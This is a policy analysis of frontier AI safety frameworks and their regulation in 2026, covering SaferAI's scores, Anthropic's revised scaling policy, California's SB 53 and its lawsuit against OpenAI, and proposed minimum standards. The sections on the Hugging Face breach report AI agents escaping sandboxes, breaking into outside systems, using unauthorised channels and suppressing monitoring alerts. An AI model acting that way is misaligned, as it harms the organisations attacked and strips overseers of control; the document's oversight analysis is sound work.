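Meta scored 75 per cent because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. xAI scored 50 per cent because it gives figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind refers to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining either term, and scored 10 per cent.

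A second criterion is whether the company expresses its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. No company scored above 10 per cent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not give the probability it would accept.

Without probabilities, a regulator can't tell whether xAI or OpenAI is more cautious. The severities they give can be compared on one scale, and OpenAI's is at least ten times higher. But a company that accepts a one in ten chance of 100 deaths is taking a greater risk than one that accepts a one in a million chance of 5,000 deaths.

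Ziosi and colleagues cite a fully specified limit from aviation, less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. AI developers would find it much harder to show that they had met such a limit, but they could at least state one. Ziosi and colleagues could not even tell whether the same level means the same danger for different risks within a single company's framework, for example whether level 4 for weapons is as dangerous as level 4 for automated AI research.

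Formal standards would not settle how much risk is acceptable either. The AI standard ISO/IEC 23894 lists factors to consider when setting risk criteria, but each organisation still sets its own. Standards also change slowly. ISO, which publishes many of them, reviews its standards only every five years. The frameworks are ahead of formal standards in some respects. Anthropic and Microsoft, for instance, use a quick initial test to decide whether a model needs a thorough one, a step that general risk-management standards rarely mention.

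### Thresholds that depend on competitors

Several companies measure risk against what their competitors do. Meta's threshold for stopping development requires that a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model might not cross it if existing tools already offer the same help. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic also had clauses letting them judge their safeguards against other companies' practices. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own model would add little risk.

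The reasoning is sound for one company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one can lower the standard for all the others, which is a rolling standard in reverse. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers raised the same worry in 2026. A regulator could keep these clauses from lowering safeguards below a common minimum.

### How much the scores depend on the scorers

One SaferAI researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two more checked the results for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, which lets outsiders challenge individual judgements but does not show what scores a separate team would have given.

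The order near the top depends heavily on how the groups of criteria are weighted. If governance had counted half as much as each of the other groups, OpenAI would have beaten Anthropic. If it had not counted at all, G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, would have fallen from third place to fifth. (SaferAI disclosed that it had helped to write G42's framework.) Individual scores matter less than the weights. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one score from 50 to 75 per cent would add only 0.4 points to a company's total. Large gaps between companies are more reliable, since no plausible weighting would bring Cohere close to Anthropic.

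The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators, but its own expert panel graded the companies and decided how to weight the indicators. For safety frameworks, the panel gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. SaferAI had put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. Some of the difference may come from changes to the frameworks between the two studies. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no framework but received a D−, one step below xAI, partly because reviewers gave them credit for their safety teams.

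Both studies, like Ziosi and colleagues, found that companies rarely use quantitative thresholds. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of Ziosi's co-authors were from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute also drew on SaferAI's evidence. But readers can confirm the finding by looking for numbers in the thresholds.

### What a high score means

Stelling and colleagues assess whether a company describes a practice, not whether the practice is good enough. Thresholds of 10% and 50% could get the same score because both are clear and measurable. A regulator that rewarded high scores would encourage clarity but would still have to compare the thresholds themselves.

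A score also does not measure whether the company keeps its promises. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing the model and its tests. A company may also do more than it promises, in which case its score understates its safety practices.

Another objection is that this kind of scoring favours long documents. SaferAI reduced the problem by excluding research papers and model cards, which would have favoured the companies that publish most, but detail within a framework still raises a score. Amazon wrote nearly three pages on securing its models and scored 74 per cent in that area, while xAI scored zero for a general statement that it had appropriate standards. Some of that difference is fair, since an auditor can check whether Amazon uses the encryption it names. Amazon's overall score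 was only 18 per cent, so length in one area was not enough for a high total.

The more serious danger is that companies will write their frameworks to score well. A company could add a paragraph for each of the 65 criteria without making its models any safer. Laws such as SB 53 discourage this by fining companies that break their promises.

The scores are based on documents, so researchers could test whether they reflect how well the safeguards work by running the same set of attacks on every company's models. If companies with better frameworks also had fewer successful attacks, the scores would be more useful to a regulator, although the result would be rough with only twelve companies.

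## How the disclosure rules worked in 2026

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. In the more than ten months since then, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, a watchdog accused OpenAI of releasing a model without promised safeguards, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The state sued OpenAI in November under older, more general laws. No court or regulator appears to have ruled publicly that any developer broke SB 53.

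Most of the record therefore consists of allegations and admissions. The reliability of an allegation depends on the evidence behind it. An admission is more reliable when it damages the company that makes it, but the company still chooses what to admit and how to explain it. A finding by a court or regulator that had heard both sides would be stronger evidence than either.

### What Anthropic changed in its policy

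Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be based on if-then commitments. For instance, if a model became capable enough to give serious help with biological weapons, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards. The policy also implied that Anthropic would pause development and release if it couldn't apply those safeguards in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

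*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, compares the old policy with the new one. The table draws on that comparison.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing if risks are too high | Implied, with an escape clause | No pledge | Lower |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | In place | Anthropic keeps them whatever competitors do | Same or slightly firmer |
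| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry | Lower |
| Making a case that automated AI research is safe | Required once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A recommendation to the industry, at a higher threshold | Lower |
| Reporting on overall risk | Mainly reports on individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models | Higher |
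| Matching a competitor's better safeguards | No general commitment | A significant effort, if the cost is comparable | Higher |

A footnote in the old policy weakened the pledge to pause by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they criticise the company for letting people believe the pledge was binding. In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification doesn't replace the pledge.

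The change to the threshold for automated research came at a convenient time. On 10 February, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. In its defence, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for each new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that same day, so it was doing some of the work that the old threshold would have required.

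The log also records an older and smaller case, in which Anthropic finished a round of tests in 2024 three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That is reasonable, but a company that revises its own rules can find a reasonable argument for changing them each time it fails to comply.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

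Anthropic (2026) published its reasons for version 3.0 on the day it took effect. One was that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A regulator that reset a minimum standard once a year would have the same difficulty.

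Anthropic also blamed politics. It had hoped that evidence of a model reaching a dangerous capability would persuade governments and other companies to act. In its view, policy instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and federal discussions about safety made little progress.

The remaining reason was that no company could put some safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that described the security needed to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". This is the easiest of the three reasons to accept, since the evidence comes from outside the company. But it applies only to the highest level of security, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic also turned the level below, which RAND had not called impossible, into a recommendation to the industry. For that, the company relies on the argument that slowing down alone would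 let less careful developers take the lead.

Williams and Freund mention another justification, which is relevant to any system of thresholds. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have meant very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Harsh penalties give firms the same incentive to avoid finding bad results, though in this case Anthropic had set the penalty itself.

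One provision of Version 3.0 closely resembles a rolling standard. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, and it could match them at comparable cost, it must make a significant effort to do so. Suppose Developer B, whose filter lets through 5 per cent of attacks, had adopted the same rule. B would have to try to match A's 2 per cent, but only if it could learn A's result and roughly what A's filter cost. Competitors rarely publish either. The rule also has no effect on the developer with the most effective safeguards. Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is strong.

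Anthropic now makes modest promises and tightens them if other developers do more, whereas the old escape clause let it relax demanding promises if they did less. If every developer copied the new approach, the standard would rise whenever one of them improved, but none would be required to improve first.

The revision required Anthropic to explain more but left less that could stop a release. Risk Reports would be valuable to a regulator that could object to their conclusions, but California has no such regulator. Williams and Freund point out that the company also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. For example, its new Frontier Safety Roadmap listed the goal of launching ambitious research projects on security, which is easy to meet. About five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had achieved this goal and replaced it with more detailed goals for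 the projects themselves, which is how revision should work.

Later versions tightened some procedures. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval.

Critics disagreed about how much the honesty of the change should count. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but that breaking them officially was better than breaking them silently later. Williams and Freund reacted more negatively at first but came to a fairly similar view. They had been particularly concerned that, without the pledge to pause, Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without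 publishing anything in return.

### Separate documents for legal duties

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and meets its legal duties through other documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework that it published in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. SB 53's 30-day rule for publishing and justifying changes may therefore not have applied to the 2026 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the biggest revision of a safety policy that year. Anthropic explained the changes anyway, but another company might not.

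OpenAI also has two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy on severe risks. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary that the EU's code of practice calls for. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts to its legal obligations.

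OpenAI designed the new framework to meet what it calls "baseline legal requirements", and uses the older Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. It says it keeps both because the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and doesn't depend on how much computation a model used.

The Governance Framework shares some content with the Preparedness Framework. For biological weapons, the second of its three tiers closely matches the Preparedness Framework's High threshold. But the Governance Framework doesn't specify which safeguards each tier requires. OpenAI commits to "appropriate" safeguards and to withholding a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable after a holistic assessment of all the evidence. It says it "may" seek advice from outside experts. An auditor would find it hard to show that OpenAI had broken any of these commitments.

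These documents are the best evidence so far on whether the law encourages companies to promise less. Both companies describe their safety plans most fully in a voluntary document and use a separate one to comply with the law, as one would expect if they feared penalties for broken promises. Version 3.0 also appeared less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

None of Anthropic's published reasons concerns liability under SB 53, and the pressures it describes would have existed without the law. The legal documents cover some risks that the voluntary ones leave out. Anthropic's Compliance Framework includes cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, which version 3.0 of its voluntary policy no longer covers. OpenAI's Governance Framework has a section on harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU's code requires developers to consider, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

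The law may therefore be making frameworks broader while giving companies a reason to keep them vague. Two companies are too few to be confident of this, and nobody knows what either would have published without the law.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53. The group said that the framework required special safeguards at that level to stop the model from misbehaving on its own, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

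*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misinterpreted the framework, although the company accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

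Even if OpenAI was right about the rule, it had to show that the model lacked this autonomy. It admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and had relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project answered that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

The outcome depends on what a developer must do when it isn't sure whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI writes in its Governance Framework that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it might have needed the extra safeguards under either reading.

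OpenAI set out its interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release, and said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The law requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework but not a clarification, so a company that wants to avoid a commitment has a reason to present the change as a clarification.

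The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No authority appears to have ruled on the claim since. The state may have investigated and found nothing, may still be investigating, or may never have started. In each case, companies and the public have no official interpretation.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company only has to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and change it when necessary. The same complaint would be harder to bring now because the Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May has no equivalent rule tying particular safeguards to a level of cyber capability. A critic would have to argue about whether the safeguards were "appropriate".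 OpenAI may have written the framework this way because of the dispute, but the EU's requirements and OpenAI's own drafting habits could also explain it.

### How the Hugging Face breach became public

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them with reduced safeguards and tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models got past these controls, compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible.

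The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

Reducing safeguards for a test is normal, as in the hypothetical pathogen test, but containment and monitoring then have to prevent the harm that the model's refusals would have prevented. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted nobody was monitoring the model that escaped.

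This is awkward for OpenAI because its Governance Framework, published less than two months earlier, describes models running in sandboxes (isolated environments) that restrict outgoing connections by default, and environments that OpenAI monitors continuously. A lawyer for the state could argue that OpenAI had failed to follow this part of its framework. OpenAI could answer that it did use a sandbox, which turned out to have a flaw, and that the passage on monitoring concerns theft by outsiders and employees, not the conduct of its models. The framework also applies to internal models only "in some cases". No court has had to choose between these readings.

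OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. It made its first announcement on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) later added that it was working with the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and with the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. In October, Willison (2026) quoted the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, as saying it had searched its sites and found activity by "rogue" OpenAI agents.

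The public learned about these events because a victim noticed an intrusion, OpenAI chose to publish reports, and another organisation searched its own records. SB 53 may have helped indirectly, since a company that knows the state could investigate has more reason to be open. But nothing in the public record came from the reports made under the law to California's Office of Emergency Services.

OpenAI changed its practices after the breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that improving monitoring and containment throughout training became more urgent because of the breach and early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

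The Next Web reports that OpenAI made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20 per cent more computation. That would add about $20 million to a run with $100 million of computing. This figure would be useful to a regulator setting a rolling standard, because it suggests that one developer can carry out the monitoring and indicates roughly what others would have to pay. The regulator would still need evidence that the monitoring catches agents that try to escape.

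### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

The breach probably didn't meet most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and there is no sign of catastrophic damage. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes the law as covering only incidents with such consequences.

That summary leaves out the clause on deception, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. The agents did get round controls, and OpenAI says they communicated through unauthorised channels. But an agent can get round controls without deceiving anyone.

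The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably wouldn't excuse OpenAI, since its test was supposed to measure hacking. It is more debatable whether the breach materially increased catastrophic risk, which the clause also requires. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, but a warning about future risk may not meet that requirement.

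Another incident may fit the definition better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this deceptively and during ordinary work, the only remaining question would be whether the incident met the definition's requirement on catastrophic risk.

OpenAI may have reported either incident to the state, but the public can't check because incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Governor Newsom seems to think the definition is too narrow, since in September he asked state agencies how to extend it to a range of incidents in which developers lose control of their models.

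The EU's rules might have required a report sooner. Its code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. But the main model was internal, and it isn't clear that the duty covers a model that has never been on the European market. The Commission could also have used its new power to demand documents confidentially, so public silence is weak evidence that it hasn't asked OpenAI about the breach.

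A coalition of US state attorneys general publicly called for transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says the company "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI says the main model was for internal use only. The difference matters because a law that applies only to released models would not have covered this incident.

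### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two legal grounds on its first page, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still matter in the case as an unlawful practice.

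The older laws give the state an advantage because, with the nuisance claim, it can argue that the testing was too dangerous in itself. Under SB 53 it would need a broken promise, a misleading statement or a missing document. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the court would have to weigh the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of the testing. SB 53 does not cover this question of adequacy.

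The state uses OpenAI's public statements as evidence of deception. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests were strictly controlled and constantly overseen. According to the state, however, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

If this argument succeeds, moving a promise from a legal framework to a voluntary one will protect a company less than it might expect. A false claim in a blog post or a voluntary policy could bring as much liability as one in the official framework. This would make published promises more trustworthy, but it would also give every company's lawyers a reason to cut specific safety claims from anything the company publishes. A duty to disclose particular facts would then matter more, because companies would volunteer fewer of them.

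The table separates the main claims by how well the evidence supports them so far.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI's own reports | Admission |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI's count, as the state describes it in the complaint | Reported admission |
| Models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026 | The complaint | Allegation |
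| OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs for weeks | The complaint | Allegation |
| OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive | The complaint | Allegation for the court to decide |
| The testing is a public nuisance | The complaint | Allegation for the court to decide |

### What the figure of 80 incidents means

According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had counted 80 times when agents escaped its control in tests. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but nobody has confirmed that each one was a cyberattack, and they may have ranged from trivial to serious.

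The figure is also hard to interpret without the total number of tests. Eighty incidents would suggest that OpenAI's containment hardly worked if they came from 1,000 tests, but not if they came from 10 million. A developer that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a low figure from a competitor wouldn't show that its agents behave better.

The state suspects that the true number is higher. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bonta's office says such attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. One way to estimate the total is to check how many attacks appear on both of two independent lists. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing some fish and then counting the marked ones in the next catch.

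Suppose, for illustration, that outside organisations search their own systems and find ten incidents involving OpenAI's agents, six of which are already on OpenAI's list. OpenAI would then seem to have found about 60 per cent of all incidents. If its list had 80, the total would be about 133 (80 ÷ 0.6). The true figure would probably be higher, because incidents that outsiders can easily notice are usually easy for the company to notice too. The method would also be little help in counting incidents that never left OpenAI's own network. But a regulator could use it to check a developer's reports without relying on trust.

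OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand it, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. CalMatters also mentions incidents in which Anthropic's agents got out of testing environments and attacked other organisations. Those incidents don't excuse OpenAI, but without figures from other developers, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's containment is unusually bad or the company has counted incidents more carefully. If the most open company is also the first to be sued, competitors may decide to count their own incidents less carefully.

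The financial penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how a court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both of the named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000. If it treated each of a million misled users as a violation, the total would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. An order to change practices could do more for safety than a fine, but it would bind only OpenAI, and a judge would have to decide what safe testing requires with little technical guidance.

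### Whether it is too early to judge

Defenders of SB 53 can reasonably reply that one year is too short to judge the law. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first annual report on incidents until January 2027, when the state's recommendations on whom the law should cover are also due. New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect, and the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules only since August. New planning rules can also start badly in industries that regulators know well. Most American fish processors still had inadequate food-safety plans three years after the plans became mandatory.

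With more time, it may become clear whether companies' legal frameworks grow vaguer with each revision, whether the attorney general ever brings a claim under SB 53 itself, and whether employees use the law's protections to report problems. Most of the evidence so far comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish a lot and attract a lot of attention. Other developers might have done better or worse without anyone noticing.

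Waiting will not change the text of the law, however. A developer can put its most demanding commitments in a document that it regards as voluntary, and no official is responsible for deciding what an ambiguous commitment means before a model goes on sale. It will remain unclear whether cases like the Hugging Face breach count as critical safety incidents until a court interprets the definition or the legislature amends it. Waiting also has a downside if the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, because it would grow about 500-fold in the three years that the fish processors had.

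If the Office of Emergency Services counts no critical safety incidents for 2026 in its January report, its official record will leave out the best-known AI safety incident of the year.

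## Proposals to turn disclosures into binding minimum standards

Several proposals from 2026 would give an official a power that no one has under SB 53, to find a developer's safety framework inadequate. A blueprint for a federal law that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August comes closest to a rolling standard. California's governor released a plan for state minimum standards in November. OpenAI's federal blueprint, from June, would add outside checks but let each developer decide whether to release its model. None of the three is law.

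### How ARI would set the minimum

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would write a framework for five risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, the developer would describe its tests, explain why they are sufficient, and express its thresholds as test results or model behaviour. A federal regulator would publish all the frameworks in one catalogue.

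After the first round of filings, the regulator would periodically review and update the minimum standards. It could, for instance, require the developer that had chosen a threshold of one half for pathogen tests to adopt the one-in-ten threshold. It would draw on developers' published commitments and research, independent safety research, the combined findings of inspections, and technical analysis from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models.

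ARI, however, would let the regulator set a minimum stricter than the best result achieved so far. It writes that proven feasibility "informs the floor but does not cap it". If no developer's filter let through fewer than 5 per cent of attacks, the regulator could still require filters to let through no more than 2 per cent. The minimum could therefore keep rising after the industry stopped improving, but developers could again argue that nobody can comply. A regulator could reduce this problem by stating which requirements are based on achieved results and giving firms longer to meet the others.

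The standards could become stricter or change form, but they could never give the public a lower safety margin than the previous cycle did. Developers can now revise their safety commitments at will, and ARI wants to stop this.

### Differences from the experimentalist cycle

ARI's plan contains most of the experimentalist cycle but leaves out peer review. Government examiners would inspect each developer, and only their combined findings would inform the next standards. In the earlier example, Developers B and C would learn that the limit was now 2 per cent. They would learn that Developer A had met it by checking whole conversations only if A published this or the regulator wrote it into the standard. The regulator could add peer review by borrowing engineers from competing firms as inspectors, as nuclear operators do, though AI developers have more reason to fear losing trade secrets.

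ARI's proposal would also give the centre more power over disagreements. Frameworks would have to include conditions for stopping, and ARI suggests that a developer should halt development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. This works like a penalty default, because the developer loses money each day the dispute lasts. If a halt costs $2 million a day and a better filter costs $10 million, for example, five days of dispute cost as much as the filter. This pressure is useful if the regulator is right, but if it is wrong, the developer may still buy a filter that does little good, and nobody will learn that its original approach was just as effective.

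### Checking compliance and adequacy separately

Under ARI's plan, examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework (compliance) and whether the framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy). Private verifiers might eventually do much of the compliance work, but the government would always assess adequacy itself, because it would use the findings to help decide what the next standards should require.

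One federal team would test models, and another would continuously inspect developers' safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks. Both are necessary because testers can find that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, and inspectors can find that the developer never ran the test. An official with these powers could also have settled the dispute over what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

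Under ARI's definition, a framework that meets the federal minimum is adequate even if the minimum is too loose. Examiners would therefore also have to report any imminent severe risk they noticed that neither the standards nor the framework addressed.

### Quarterly reports on automated research

If AI models do more of the work of building new models, every other risk could grow faster than the regulator can revise its standards. ARI would therefore require confidential reports on automated research every quarter, and within four business days of any major change. If the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow by about 70 per cent between quarterly reports and eightfold between annual reviews.

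The reports would focus on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI-written output that humans review. Suppose AI agents make 2,000 changes to a developer's software each day, and staff check 100 of them at random. If ten of the changes are dangerous, the staff have only about a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. A regulator who knew the review rate could do this calculation, but would learn almost nothing from a developer's assurance that "humans remain in the loop".

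Under ARI's proposal, developers would not be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone. This lowers *S*, what a firm loses by reporting a bad result, but not to zero, since a report could still reveal that the developer had broken its framework, or lead to stricter reporting duties and standards. The public would see summaries of only the part of each disclosure that covers safety, evaluation and oversight.

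### California's November report

In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which followed the summer's attacks by AI agents, Governor Newsom asked for advice on four changes to state law: placing verifiers inside developers' laboratories, having verifiers check frameworks and other required documents, requiring a "kill switch", and widening the definition of a critical safety incident. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes further and proposes that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

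UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give state regulators their unredacted findings. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can keep the full text of its framework to itself unless the attorney general demands it. CalMatters lists other recommendations, including shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and giving whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

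The plan would set a minimum standard and provide someone to judge developers against it, but the announcement gives no method for raising that minimum. The state would refer to national and international standards, which often change slowly. It would also receive verifiers' findings in full, so it could use them to compare developers. Legislators would have to make this comparison a legal duty, because an agency may otherwise never act on the findings it holds.

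They would also have to decide who must comply. The governor's office wants baseline standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. A start-up that adapts someone else's model probably could not afford the same continuous testing as OpenAI, and might not need it.

The report also recommends letting the state limit the use of AI to design AI. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, explains that the state could cap the computing power a company devotes to this work. A percentage cap would let automated research grow with a company's chip supply. For example, a developer allowed to use 20 per cent of its chips for automated research could double that research by doubling its supply from 100,000 to 200,000 chips. A cap on the total amount of computing power would prevent this, but would restrict the largest companies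 most.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

California already has two laws on outside checks, both more modest, which Newsom signed in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence. SB 813, which takes effect in January 2027, creates a system for recognising independent verifiers with enough expertise to assess a model's safety. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary.

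A June draft of SB 813 came closer to a rolling standard. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a new commission would have published two kinds of standard and reviewed them at least once a year. "Minimum compliance" standards would have covered whether a model met state law's requirements, and "advanced safety" standards whether it went well beyond them and followed emerging best practice.

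The draft made the more demanding test, the advanced standard, optional. SB 53 sets no limit on risk, so a developer whose framework called for action only once half of its assisted volunteers succeeded could have met the minimum standard by following that framework. Assessment against the advanced standard could have shown that this threshold was too loose, but under the draft, failing to meet a standard would not by itself create liability. The final law put the state's Government Operations Agency in charge instead of the proposed commission.

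A voluntary system could help a later mandatory one, since the state has to find competent verifiers before it can require developers to use them. Newsom's order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verifiers, and until 1 December 2027 to carry out a second set of duties, which apparently concern the auditor registry. If the legislature required verification early in 2027, developers might have to wait months for a qualified verifier.

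### Emergency orders

ARI and California's report would both let officials stop a dangerous model at once, but differ over who must go to court. ARI's order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force during the court's review, but would lapse if the review took too long. The court could uphold it only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under California's report, the order would stand unless the developer persuaded a court to suspend it.

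ARI's version protects developers better against a mistaken or political order, while California's is safer if a court is slow or the government's lawyers miss a deadline. California's version would also require officials to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance so that other developers could learn from the case.

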